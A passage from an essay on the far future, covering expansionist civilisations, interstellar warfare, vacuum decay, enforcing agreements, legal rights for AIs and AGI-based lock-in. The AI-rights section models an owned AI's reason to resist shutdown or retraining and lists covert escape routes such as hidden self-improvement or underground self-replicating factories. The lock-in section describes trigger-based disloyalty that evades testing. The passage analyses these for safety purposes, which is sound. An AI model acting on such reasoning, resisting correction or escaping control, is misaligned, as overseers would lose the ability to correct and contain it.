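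Ćirković thinks natural selection produced the urge to fill every available space, so he expects it to fade once minds no longer reproduce biologically. Such minds would not need to expand for energy either. Fusion in a star turns less than 1% of its mass into energy, and the gravity of a dead star holds at least ten times as much usable energy. He adds that forces built to seize other star systems could also oppress citizens at home. He regards Hanson's wildfire scenario as almost a proof that expansion is absurd, because any society that foresaw it would choose another path.

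This may be a good description of most societies, but a few exceptions are enough to start a race. If 999 civilisations stay at home and one settles a million stars, almost every inhabited star belongs to the one that expanded. Selection acts on anything that copies itself with variations, including software. A society cannot stop others from expanding just by staying at home. Sandberg and colleagues, who include Ćirković, acknowledge that a single unusual civilisation, or even a group within one, could break a general pattern of restraint. They suggest that an older civilisation might enforce the pattern.

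Ćirković observes that city-states have historically been far more common than empires, of which he counts no more than two dozen, though he calls this his weakest argument. Their number doesn't show that they can survive competition. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that sovereign territorial states had advantages over other forms of organisation, including a greater capacity for war. Most of Europe's city-states eventually became part of larger states.

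Ćirković still supports settling space. His later reply to a critic of colonisation, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, warns that people might take sceptical arguments too seriously and so delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. His city-state model is most useful as evidence that a society can live well without expanding, and gives much less reason to think that every society will choose not to expand.

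### Whether competition between states erodes welfare

Competition might also change how civilisations treat their own members, even if none of them becomes a locust. According to Schaeffer's notes on the workshop talk, MacInnes and Dafoe argue that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well the society competes. Over time, competition therefore selects among institutions. If competition is strong enough, a technology that seems harmless can make people worse off by giving an advantage to institutions that limit their welfare.

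Schaeffer wondered whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. Its premises are close to platitudes, but its conclusion is not. A factory robot can hurt workers even if nobody uses it against them, because states that neglect their workers can now outgrow states that don't.

Even a small advantage in growth could matter over a long period. Suppose states that neglect their citizens begin with 1% of the world's resources and grow by 3% a year, while the others grow by 2%. The states that neglect their citizens would hold half of the world's resources after about 470 years. This assumes that their advantage lasts and that the other states neither copy them nor combine against them.

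Patell's counterexample was a welfare-preserving equilibrium between two states, but the number of states could matter. If one of two states cuts welfare to buy weapons and the other immediately does the same, both end up with poorer citizens and no more security, so neither has much reason to start. If there is also a third state that is slow to respond, the extra weapons might be worth the lost welfare.

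Neither MacInnes and Dafoe's argument nor Patell's reply shows how often erosion would happen. History is a poor guide, because competition used to make people more valuable to their rulers. *Technological change and the international system* finds that over the past two hundred years countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread more widely among states, and links this faster adoption to leaders' fear of foreign rivals. That fear could lead rulers to improve schools while new technology needed educated workers, but it would not do so if machines did all the work.

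### What a competitive world might keep

A world that had lost its humans to competition might still contain things of value. Carlsmith warns that the word "locust" makes this harder to see. Successful locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be extremely intelligent. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, their world would contain a lot of consciousness. It might also contain changing strategies and rival ways of life, which would make it less monotonous than a universe of paperclips.

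Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure, beauty and love. Powerful agents may cooperate with one another because they benefit from it, but that gives them no reason to be kind to the weak, and they would still fight wars. An audience member objected that markets are also competitive, yet they reward those who give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to the wishes of whoever can pay, and nothing guarantees that the richest agents will want anything good, or even be conscious.

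Nobody can yet test these guesses about what consciousness requires and which strategies win. An intelligent locust might also do best by releasing a simple self-copying machine in every galaxy, and then even intelligence would be rare. Carlsmith thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly be bad enough that people should not risk it. The success of liberal societies over the past century does not reassure him much, because that record covers only a tiny part of the range of possible political systems.

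### What non-interference would have to forbid

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would require people to prevent or restrain much competition, at least from locusts. He also finds this frightening, and compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him. An authority able to foresee and stop every dangerous competitor could become a tyranny, or a monopoly under which nobody discovers anything new.

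The ordinary rule of non-interference does not justify such control, because a community that only grows has not forced, harmed or covertly steered anyone. To restrain such a community, the rule would have to change. It could count taking too many unclaimed stars as a harm to everyone else who could have used them, much as UniGov counts carbon emissions, or it could limit how communities reproduce or which minds they create.

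| Limit | What it forbids | What inspectors must check | What it misses | How an enforcer could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On growth | Settling more than an agreed share of space, or burning too much to get there | Launches, exhaust and large construction | Weapons built within the agreed share | Fix the shares to favour early settlers |
| On reproduction | Making more children or copies than a quota allows | Births and every running mind | One huge mind, or machines that do not count as members | Decide who may have a family |
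| On creating minds | Building minds that value only growth | Designs, before anyone runs them | Ordinary communities that slowly become more like locusts | Call any ambitious rival a locust |

Limits on growth fit non-interference best, because they govern the space between communities and not life inside them. They also remove a central assumption of Hanson's model, that whoever reaches a star first may keep it. A locust confined to its own stars could burn them as fast as it liked without taking anyone else's. How to set each community's share is a separate dispute, and a permanent limit could be unfair to communities that form later.

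Growth limits do not stop a population from outgrowing its territory. A family that doubles every 30 years grows about a billionfold in 900 years. The AI guardian described earlier would make children or copies divide their parent's share, so each descendant would have about a billionth of the original. The neighbours would lose nothing, but the descendants would be desperately poor through no fault of their own. A quota on births or copies would prevent this but require far more control over private life. An order could reserve the quota for communities whose growth would otherwise leave new members without enough to live on.

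A ban on creating locusts is the most intrusive of the three, because inspectors would have to judge what minds value. It is also hard to define who counts as a locust, because values can change gradually. A company may at first seek growth to pay its staff and later seek it for its own sake, and Carlsmith expects competition to favour agents that make this change. A ban could cover the clearest cases, such as a machine designed to copy itself without limit, but it would not stop other agents from gradually coming to value growth for its own sake.

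Whether an order needs such a ban depends largely on whether communities can defend their territory. If defence takes few resources, limits on growth may be enough, since a locust could do little beyond its own borders. If attackers have the advantage, a locust that stayed within its share while building weapons would threaten everyone, and waiting for it to attack might be fatal.

Any of these limits would have to bind the parties before the first probes left. A pursuer travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light would need 110 years to make up each year of head start held by a probe travelling at 99%. A probe with a 1,000-year lead could cross the Milky Way before the pursuer caught it.

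## Attack, defence and shared hazards between stars

A pursuer can travel only slightly faster than an early probe because nothing travels faster than light. The same limit applies to everything separate civilisations do to or for one another, from calling for help to invading.

### Distance, speed and warning

If a civilisation breaks an agreement at a distance *d* from its enforcers, the news travels at light speed, *c*, and takes *d/c* to reach them. A force that leaves at once at speed *v* takes another *d/v* to arrive, so the total response time is *d/c* + *d/v*.

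The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light-years away. News of a breach there would take 4.2 years to reach us, and a force travelling at half the speed of light would take another 8.4 years to arrive, for a total of 12.6 years. Across 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way, the response would take 300,000 years. Faster travel can't reduce the total below 2*d/c*, where *d* is the distance and *c* is the speed of light. That limit is 8.4 years even for the nearest star. The offender also keeps growing in the meantime. If its industry doubles every year, it will be more than 6,000 times larger after 12.6 years, so a force that matched the offender's strength at the time of the breach would be far too small.

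A defender that sees the launch of an attack has a warning time of *d/v* − *d/c*, because light from the launch arrives before the attackers do. The last column of the table gives the kinetic energy per kilogram in megatons of TNT.

| Speed of the attack | Warning from 4.2 light-years | Warning from 100,000 light-years | Energy per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.2 years | 100,000 years | 3 megatons |
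| 90% | 170 days | 11,000 years | 28 megatons |
| 99% | 15 days | 1,000 years | 130 megatons |
| A beam of light | None | None | Not applicable |

The attacker has to supply this energy at launch, and the target receives it on impact. Getting a 1,000-tonne ship to half the speed of light would take more than a century of the world's present electricity output, but the Sun gives off as much energy in about 40 microseconds. A young colony therefore could not launch ships this fast, but a civilisation that captures much of its star's light could do so easily. Conquest is harder than destruction because a ship that has to stop at its destination must also get rid of all that energy, while one sent only to destroy something need not.

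The expansion of the universe adds a barrier that no known technology could cross. Gravity holds the Milky Way, Andromeda and their smaller neighbours together in the Local Group, but galaxies beyond it are receding ever faster. More than 100 billion years from now, nothing outside the group will be able to affect anything inside it. Some galaxies that settlers from Earth could reach are already too far apart for anything to travel between them. Eventually, civilisations in different groups of galaxies will be unable to attack each other or to stop cruelty in each other's groups. Civilisations in the same group will remain within range of each other.

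### Is territory in space easier to hold than to take?

Defence dominance means that holding territory requires far fewer resources than taking it. As *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* explains, the balance usually concerns a particular pair of parties and a particular territory, so a civilisation might be safe at home but unable to protect its newest colony. MacAskill warns against confusing defence dominance with technology that makes protecting things easier than destroying them. Nuclear weapons are purely destructive, yet they favour defenders because even a much stronger aggressor does not want to be hit by them.

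He thinks it more likely than not that star systems are defence-dominant, though he is not confident. An attacker would have to move resources over many light-years, probably in full view. It could not aim precisely from home, because it would see the defender's positions as they were years earlier, and the defender could keep moving things at random. The defender could also surround its system with dust, since even a speck causes a violent explosion when a ship hits it at close to light speed. As a last resort, the defender could threaten to destroy whatever the attacker came to take.

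A space habitat can easily defend itself against beams by moving at random. An attacker 4.2 light-years away sees where the habitat was 4.2 years ago, and a beam takes another 4.2 years to arrive. If the habitat can change its speed by one kilometre a second, it could by then be 265 million kilometres from where the attacker expects it, ignoring the star's gravity, which is nearly twice the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

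A projectile that steers itself can correct its aim as it approaches, but the defender only has to push it off course. Suppose one is approaching at 90% of light speed, and telescopes first detect it by light that left it when it was a light-year away. It will arrive about 40 days later. A beam fired immediately would meet it 21 days before impact, and a sideways push of 10 metres a second would then make it miss by about 18,000 kilometres, nearly three times the Earth's radius. The projectile could steer back, but only until its fuel ran out. An invasion fleet would fare even worse, because it would have to brake in view of its enemy and then fight a whole star system's industry with only what it had brought.

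Targets that cannot dodge are much more vulnerable, and an attacker can predict the paths of stars and planets far into the future. In the comments on Carlsmith's talk, one reader put the chance of defence dominance at about 80%, because things in space are far apart and whoever arrives first can protect them for a small fraction of their value. The same reader conceded that the most efficient large structures might be easy to attack because they could not change course fast enough. If so, a cautious civilisation would have to give up its best power stations. Layered division has a similar problem, since it keeps ordinary human life on a planet with a predictable orbit.

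Jordan Stone, a researcher at Imperial College London, has changed his mind about whether attackers would win a war between stars. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), he expected them to win, because a more powerful weapon would eventually overcome any defence he could think of. He later estimated that in a contest over energy between two equal, developed star systems, a defender could hold off an all-out attack with a fifth of its own output, or perhaps a twentieth. But he thought newly arrived ships would be easy to attack for the first 20 years or so, until they had built large power stations around the star. Biological people would also remain vulnerable, because an attacker could spread lethal radiation over a wide area even without disabling the machines that defend it.

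These figures are judgements, because nobody has fought a war between stars or built the weapons for one. The reader who gave the 80% supported it with only a few sentences. That reader also inferred that leaving locusts unrestrained would lose about 20% of the future's value. That estimate is too low, because defence dominance protects whoever arrives first, including locusts if they reached empty stars before anyone else.

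Past advantages for defenders have not lasted. MacAskill cites castles and trenches, which worked until attackers found new weapons. An advantage in space could become permanent if invention ended, and Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes this as possible once a society has discovered essentially everything there is to discover.

### Walls that protect everyone

Strong defences protect a peaceful community and an abusive one equally well. If defences are weak, outsiders can reach victims of abuse, but non-interference then depends on the goodwill of whoever is strongest.

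A moderate advantage for defence may be useful. Suppose *n* civilisations each have one unit of strength, and an attacker needs *k* units to overcome one unit of defence. If *k* is between 1 and *n* − 1, no civilisation can conquer another alone, but all the others together can overcome any one of them. With ten civilisations and a *k* of 5, Stone's lower estimate, each is safe from any single neighbour, but the other nine could act together against one that tortured its members. With a *k* of 20, his upper estimate, even all nine would fail.

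This resembles the narrow range of strength within which a common force is safe, and it has the same weakness. When *k* is 5, any six civilisations that could free a tortured population could also divide up a peaceful neighbour, as three powers once divided Poland. Distance narrows the range further. A force crossing half the galaxy needs more resources and arrives later, so in practice only nearby civilisations could intervene.

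Destruction may be easier than conquest for rescuers too. They might easily wreck an abusive community's habitats but have no way to capture them intact, and wrecking them would kill the people they came to save. Rulers could also use MacAskill's last resort and threaten to kill their own subjects if anybody approached.

MacAskill doesn't regard frozen borders as lock-in, because ideas can still spread across them and change a society from within. This is somewhat reassuring where communities are in contact, but a regime that had strong defences and effectively blocked outside information would be protected from foreign ideas as well as invasion.

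### A head start in the solar system

If star systems are easy to hold, early settlers could keep what they take, and their success may depend on an earlier contest at home. Stone describes three stages at which a single actor might gain control of humanity's long-term future. The actor could take control of the Earth with AI or self-replicating machines, of the solar system with a Dyson swarm (a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun), or of the galaxy with fast probes. Stone gives the Earth about 70% of the weight in determining the future, the solar system about 30%, and the race to other stars almost none, because an actor with most of the Sun's energy could launch faster probes than anyone else and stop rivals from launching theirs.

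A head start would matter in building a Dyson swarm because each collector powers the mining and manufacture of more collectors. Stone uses a published 31-year plan in which 99% of the material comes in the last four years. If two actors' swarms double every year and one starts five years late, the later swarm will have one thirty-second as many collectors when the leader runs out of room. The leader could also build closer to the Sun and shade the other's collectors. Stone estimates that a rival who noticed a $500 million project four years into its growth would need to spend $40 billion to catch up.

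Readers of Stone's argument doubted that such a gap would arise. If everyone with the technology could see how much they would lose by waiting a year, they would all start at once. Growth on Earth might also settle the contest before anybody had built much in space. Another reader objected that most of the machinery does not exist yet, and that developing it quickly would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide. Stone himself gives only a 20% chance that someone could disguise a swarm as asteroid mining, and he thinks the disguise would not last long.

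These objections apply mainly to a secret dash. An actor could also get ahead openly, by controlling access to space. Forethought has discussed on its podcast how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the United States could use this lead to shut rivals out. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, firing lasers from the ground, or striking launch sites. The targets would be fixed and only minutes away, so defenders would have few of the advantages they would have between stars. The period before anyone settles other star systems may therefore be the most dangerous and the most decisive.

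### Hazards that no border stops

So far the danger has come from someone who wants territory. Stone's 2025 essay is about catastrophes that could destroy a whole galactic civilisation, wherever they began. People often argue that settling space makes humanity safer, because an asteroid or a plague on one planet would spare the rest. Stone argues that beyond a certain point it does the opposite. His case has four premises, the last of them implicit:

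1. Some technologies could destroy a civilisation of any size, and no defence would stop them.
2. Any advanced star system has some chance of setting one off, by accident or on purpose.
3. Settlement creates a great many such systems, too far apart to supervise one another and likely to drift apart in their values.
4. The chance for each system does not fall fast enough over time to make up for their number.

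If all four hold, catastrophe is almost certain eventually. Suppose each system has a one in ten billion chance of causing a catastrophe in any given century. For a single system, the chance over 50,000 years would be about one in 20 million. With 100 million independent systems, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1% per century, 63% over 10,000 years and more than 99% over 50,000 years.

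The result depends heavily on the fourth premise. If the total risk were 1% in the first century and halved every century after, the chance of surviving for ever would be about 98%. MacAskill uses the same kind of mathematics to show how a regime could last indefinitely if its risk of collapse kept shrinking fast enough. The result also assumes that the systems act independently. If they all relied on AIs that refused to do dangerous experiments, adding more systems would add much less risk, but they would all share any flaw in those AIs. Stone has since written that if advanced civilisations converge on the same moral views, that would be among the strongest reasons to worry less.

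Stone lists ten kinds of catastrophe and guesses how likely each is to be possible and to be fatal. He suspects that at least half of the real dangers are missing from his list. He is certain that hostile self-replicating machines are possible, and gives them a 75% chance of being able to end a galactic civilisation. Anyone who accepts the arguments for defence dominance should fear these machines less, because they are attackers. He gives strange matter, a hypothetical substance that converts ordinary matter on contact, a 20% chance of being real, and thinks an advanced civilisation could probably contain it. Vacuum decay, which he gives a 50% chance of being possible, is his clearest example of a danger with no defence.

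### Vacuum decay

In physics, a vacuum is a state in which the fields filling space have settled at a minimum of energy. The present vacuum may be only metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow halfway down a hill. If some region reached a lower state, it could expand at close to the speed of light and destroy all atoms in its path. Anyone in its path would have almost no warning, because the region's edge would arrive just after the first light from the event.

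*Destroying the universe* examines whether anyone could set off vacuum decay, which it compares to bubbles forming in a fizzy drink. The energy of a bubble of radius *r* is 4π*r*²σ − (4/3)π*r*³ε, where σ is the energy needed per unit of surface area and ε is the energy released per unit of volume. A bubble with a radius below 2σ/ε shrinks away, because growing would take more energy than it released. A larger bubble grows without limit. Quantum effects could produce a large enough bubble by chance, and Quanta Magazine's *Vacuum of Space to Decay Sooner Than Expected (but Still Not Soon)* (2024) reports that this may happen 10,000 times sooner than physicists had thought, though still not for a very long time. For Stone's argument, the relevant danger is that somebody could produce such a bubble with technology.

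Physicists disagree about whether advanced technology could trigger vacuum decay. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), Stone, Saleh and colleagues contacted 105 experts and received 20 replies. On average, respondents put the probability that the vacuum is metastable at 45.6%. Many agreed that the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, predicts metastability, but they disagreed about whether to trust it at energies far beyond any experiment. When asked how likely it is that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger a decay if the vacuum is metastable, eleven respondents answered 0% and five answered 90% or more.

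The reported average for this second question was 18.8%, but the individual answers imply a higher one. Five people answered at least 90%, one answered 50% and one answered 10%, which gives an average of at least 25.5% across all 20 people. The experts were more divided than either average suggests. Several of those who answered 0% argued that the hot early universe, or natural events since then, would already have set off a decay if anything could. Those who gave high figures argued that a sufficiently advanced civilisation can do anything the laws of physics allow. The sample was small and self-selected, and Stone and colleagues stress that the results have no bearing on the safety of existing or planned physics facilities.

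*Destroying the universe* puts the chance that the vacuum is metastable at about 90%, and the chance that a galactic civilisation could deliberately trigger its decay at about 25%. One possible route needs less than a kilojoule of energy, about enough to lift a heavy adult by a metre, but a very large number of short-lived particles would have to converge in exactly the right pattern. Another route, through tiny black holes, might require a particle accelerator almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way. The essay also argues that the universe's survival so far is better evidence against accidental decay than against deliberate engineering, because natural collisions at enormous energies have involved pairs of particles, never large numbers arranged in this way.

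These details affect how many actors Stone should count. If a trigger requires a machine the size of a galaxy, only civilisations that control a galaxy are dangerous, and others might notice the construction in time. Stone has suggested keeping each civilisation's resources below what it would need to cause such a catastrophe. This could prevent a civilisation from building a giant accelerator, but not a small device that needed only extraordinary precision.

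### Outrunning a catastrophe, or preventing it

One reply to Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* was that fast probes heading in opposite directions would soon be beyond the reach of any single disaster. If the disaster spreads at light speed, the probes have a chance of escaping only because the universe is expanding. Without expansion, it would catch a probe travelling at 99% of light speed, even one with a lead of a million light-years, though this would take 100 million years.

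*Destroying the universe* includes a simple model of such a chase. If a decay begins at home a time *t* after settlers leave, a frontier that keeps moving at a fraction *b* of light speed escapes when *b* is greater than e^(−*t/H*), where *H* is about 17 billion years, the timescale on which the universe expands. If *t* is a million years, the settlers must maintain 99.994% of light speed. At 99.9%, they escape only if the decay begins at least about 17 million years after they leave. A successful escape would preserve some civilisation, but the decay would still destroy most of what people had built behind the frontier.

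Another reader of Stone's essay objected to the word "probably" in its title. In this reader's view, a civilisation that has begun a Dyson swarm is nearly impossible to wipe out unless current physics is badly wrong, so interstellar travel carries "unacknowledged tail risks" but probably does not lead to doom. This view fits the evidence on vacuum decay better than Stone's title does. A tail risk could still justify precautions, because the loss would be huge and irreversible.

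Precautions would have to work locally and in advance, because a disaster that spreads at light speed leaves no time to respond. Some readers suggested sending AI monitors with every expedition. Stone wants a governing system that travels with the settlers or ahead of them, knows every route to catastrophe, can observe any attempt and has the power to stop it. He admits that these requirements come close to describing God, and that the idea "has very authoritarian vibes". Such a system would also be hard to impose later, because a settlement that could defend itself with few resources could refuse to admit the monitors.

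Stone thinks the most likely reason for deliberately destroying a galaxy would be to end vast suffering. If he is right, an order that tolerates cruelty behind strong defences endangers others as well as the victims, because someone who cannot reach the victims may decide that destroying everything is the only way to help them.

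## Making agreements hold over long times and distances

A civilisation that promises not to attack its neighbours, or not to try experiments that could destroy the galaxy, has to keep the promise while the other parties are years or centuries away. It might do so because it would lose more by cheating than it would gain. Alternatively, its founders could entrust the promise to AI systems that uphold it whatever later generations want.

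### When keeping an agreement pays

Suppose two civilisations decide every year whether to keep an agreement. While both keep it, each gets a yearly benefit *R*. A civilisation that cheats gets a larger yearly benefit, *T*, until punishment arrives *k* years after the breach, and from then on gets only *P*, which is smaller than *R*. The delay *k* is the time it takes for news of the breach to reach the other civilisation's star and for a punishing force to travel back.

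The discount factor, δ, is the weight a civilisation gives to next year compared with this one. If δ is 0.95, it discounts the future by about 5% a year. The weights of all years add up to 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), and the years after the first *k* make up a share δᵏ of that total. A cheat's weighted average benefit is therefore (1 − δᵏ)*T* + δᵏ*P*. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if *R* is no smaller than this, which rearranges to:

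δᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. The table gives the most a civilisation can discount the future before it gains by cheating, assuming that enforcers travel at half the speed of light. The last column uses a much harsher punishment, *P* = −95, which lowers the right-hand side to 0.02.

| Distance to the enforcers | Delay | Highest yearly discounting | With the harsher punishment |
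|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light-years (nearest star) | 12.6 years | 5% | 27% |
| 100 light-years | 300 years | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 light-years (width of the Milky Way) | 300,000 years | 0.0002% | 0.0013% |

A government may discount the future because it is impatient, or because it might fall before the punishment arrives. If the risk of falling is its only reason, and that risk is the same every year, it must expect to last about 19 years to be deterred in the first case and about 433,000 years in the last. No human government has lasted anywhere near 433,000 years. A harsher punishment helps, but it cannot make up for a delay thousands of times longer.

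A large agreement would therefore have to rely on neighbours to enforce it. If each star system disciplined those about four light-years away, the delay in responding to a breach would be 12.6 years wherever it happened. But distant members could not easily check that the neighbours were doing their job, and the neighbours might prefer to take a share of the cheat's gains.

### What the calculation assumes

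The most important assumption is that the others always detect a breach and punish it successfully. If they do so only with probability *p*, the condition becomes *p*δᵏ ≥ 0.5 with the original numbers. No amount of patience then makes the agreement hold if *p* is below one half.

The value of *p* might be low because a fast-growing cheat could outgrow the force sent against it before that force arrived, and strong defences would also protect it. The others could still cut off contact, but civilisations that barely trade would lose little. If the cheat still gets 3 a year after being cut off, as much as it got by cooperating, the threshold rises to 1 and the agreement fails for any civilisation that discounts the future at all.

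The other parties must also be willing to punish a breach. Ending their own cooperation may be in their interest, but sending a fleet is a sacrifice. A civilisation considering a breach may doubt that anyone would make that sacrifice over something that will be centuries old by the time the fleet arrives.

The simple model has no false alarms either. A civilisation watching through a telescope might mistake a mine for a weapons factory, and if punishment were endless, that one mistake would end cooperation for ever. Shorter punishments deter less. With the original numbers, a cheat gains 2 a year until the punishment starts, then loses 2 a year while it lasts. Because the gain comes first, a punishment only as long as the delay never deters a civilisation that discounts the future. If the delay is 12.6 years, a punishment twice that long deters civilisations that discount by less than about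 3.7% a year, but an innocent civilisation convicted by mistake would be punished for 25 years.

Finally, the relationship must have no known end. Nobody can punish a breach in the last *k* years before contact ends, so both sides expect cheating in that period. They therefore have nothing to lose by cheating in the *k* years before it, and the same reasoning works back to the present. Civilisations in galaxies that are drifting out of each other's reach would face this problem if they could calculate when contact would end. Never cooperating is an equilibrium even in an open-ended relationship that meets the condition, because a civilisation that expects the other to cheat has no reason to cooperate.

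### Trade and legal rights between humans and AIs

Humans and AIs on the same planet can communicate without long delays, but they may still be unable to trust each other. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law could help by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Their argument is based on human safety, so it does not depend on whether AIs are conscious.

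Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner has a reason to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has a reason to prevent that. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

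Some obvious remedies fail. Legal penalties would not deter an AI that already expects its owner to shut it down. An AI would find it hard to trust a right not to be shut down, because humans would gain by withdrawing it. The parties could not rely on courts to enforce a peace treaty, because the winner of a war would control whatever courts were left.

Small deals are easier to enforce. Suppose an AI offers a vaccine design in return for computing time. Without a court, each side is tempted to take what it is offered and give nothing back. The benefits are again 5 for cheating a partner who delivers, 3 for an honest exchange and 1 for no deal. A court that awards damages removes the temptation. An attack would bring one side a single gain of 5,000 but end all trade, and with it the gain of 3 from each future deal. The total gain from trade would exceed 5,000 after 1,667 deals.

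Discounting is a bigger problem for this calculation than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They leave it out and say that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed. But an endless series of deals is worth at most 3/(1 − δ), where δ is now the discount factor from one deal to the next. This exceeds 5,000 only if each side discounts by less than 0.06% per deal, and above that rate no number of deals is enough. With a deal every day, the limit is a generous 20% or so a year. Between the nearest stars, where an offer and its reply take at least 8.4 years, the limit for deals made one at a time is only about 0.007% a year. The parties could make many deals at once, but they would need something left to exchange. Designs and discoveries are the easiest goods to send between stars, and a civilisation that had discovered everything would no longer need to buy them.

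The model also keeps the prize for attacking at 5,000, although successful trade would give the winner more to seize. Salib and Goldstein respond to the worry about growing AI power by pointing out that war destroys resources. Suppose a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side then expects 40%, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning, it would expect 76% from war and humans would expect 4%. Some peaceful divisions would still be better for both, but the AI would reject any that gave humans more than 24%. An AI that was sure to win without destroying anything would have no reason to leave humans a share, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails against such an AI.

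It also fails if humans have nothing to offer. Salib and Goldstein think human labour could stay valuable for a long time through comparative advantage, depending on what AIs are short of. They imagine an AI that only wants to discover prime numbers. If it is short of computer chips, it may pay people to maintain its machines so that it can use every chip for mathematics. If it is short of energy, people become a burden because they use energy too, so Duvenaud's doubt about a last human niche applies here too.

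The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from humans, who could not make thousands of copies of themselves. Salib and Goldstein cite a review of the research in which studies linking trade to peace outnumbered those finding the opposite by about two to one. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

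One reader objected that copying would let AIs expand without anyone noticing. A person who wants power needs allies, and rivals can see those allies gathering. An AI might instead improve itself on hardware it already had, or start a self-replicating factory underground or elsewhere in the solar system. Humans and law-abiding AIs would have to catch every such attempt. Other AIs would have a reason to help, since a rival that escaped control would threaten them too, but they might also join it.

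Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on duties. An AI might have to log how it used its computing power, and could not buy weapons or improve itself without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI escape control, because it might be too late to act once the breach did visible harm. These duties give an AI more to lose, but they deter it only if it expects to be caught, so they would work best on AIs that humans could already monitor fairly well.

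Even if both sides would gain more from trade than from war, either might attack because it fears the other is about to. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak, as a costly signal that humans intend to cooperate. A civilisation that met a much younger one could send the same signal by trading fairly when it could take what it wanted.

### Institutions that carry the agreement with them

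Founders who cannot rely on the parties' future interests to sustain an agreement could build an institution that keeps upholding it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a wide variety of values, and institutions that pursue them, for millions of years and plausibly trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They mostly leave aside whether anyone would or should build such an institution.

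A written constitution leaves later readers to guess what its writers would have thought about new situations. An institution with AGI could preserve the founders' values by storing a whole mind that had discussed the agreement with them at length, and asking it to judge unclear cases. It might also store digital copies of the founders' brains.

Copying errors are manageable. In a discussion of the paper, one participant estimated that a petabyte of data, about a thousand one-terabyte drives' worth, could very probably be kept intact for a billion years using 25 times the storage, provided that somebody kept replacing worn-out hardware. The scheme stores every bit five times, resets each group of five to its majority value once a day, and keeps five complete archives in different places. The extra storage would be large for all of a civilisation's data but small for the minds of a few judges.

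**Making the AIs loyal.** The AIs' goals also have to match the stored values. Nobody yet knows how to ensure this, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that a lasting institution would only have to solve an easier version of the problem. Its AIs would not have to be smarter than humans. If the institution was already dominant, its AIs would also not have to compete with less careful designs, so it could spend years examining each AI. If the problem still proves too hard, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AIs to end up in charge, rather than humans returning to ordinary politics.

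**Resisting drift.** An AI that stores its values separately from its knowledge could learn without changing what it wants. Human values are spread across many habits and intuitions, and if AIs are similar, new experience might shift them. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes several safeguards:

- Reset AIs frequently to a version that has passed its tests.
- Have AIs with less exposure to new ideas supervise those with more.
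- For important decisions, start several fresh copies of the original judge, brief each one differently and let them discuss the case.
- Test copies in simulated crises, and inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

Testing could miss a disloyal AI that waits for a signal its testers cannot produce. For example, it might misbehave only when shown the factors of an enormous number that nobody has yet factorised. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising an AI whenever it meets such an input, and using tools that read its internal workings directly. They also warn that resetting and testing minds in these ways could be a moral catastrophe if the minds can suffer.

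Voting among copies of a judge helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of five copies has a 1% chance of error. If the errors are independent, a majority is wrong about once in 100,000 decisions. But if one case in 1,000 contains an argument that fools every copy, the panel will be wrong at least once in 1,000 decisions, however many copies it has.

A reader of the paper described how this might happen. A civilisation devoted to happiness discovers a design for minds that seems to produce twice as much happiness from the same resources. The argument for the design exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the civilisation's AIs share. The new minds produce something else, so the civilisation abandons happiness in practice even though everyone remains loyal to it.

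Finnveden and colleagues mention the extreme option of stopping the institution's AIs from thinking about philosophy. The reader doubted that any filter could recognise every dangerous argument, and pointed out that new technologies often raise philosophical questions. The institution could also halt technological progress, but it might then be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable. The reader cared less about whether permanence was possible than about how much a civilisation would have to give up for it. Preserving a civilisation's values would not be worthwhile if it meant giving up 99% of what the civilisation could have achieved.

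**Preventing revolt.** Human regimes often change when leaders die or soldiers desert. AIs need not age, and loyal AIs would do the jobs that now require human supporters. Past instability may therefore be a poor guide to the future, although researchers disagree about its causes. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer.

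The institution could also watch everyone. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall and wealth to grow. They think the institution could manage with much less surveillance, as long as it stopped anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving for unclaimed space.

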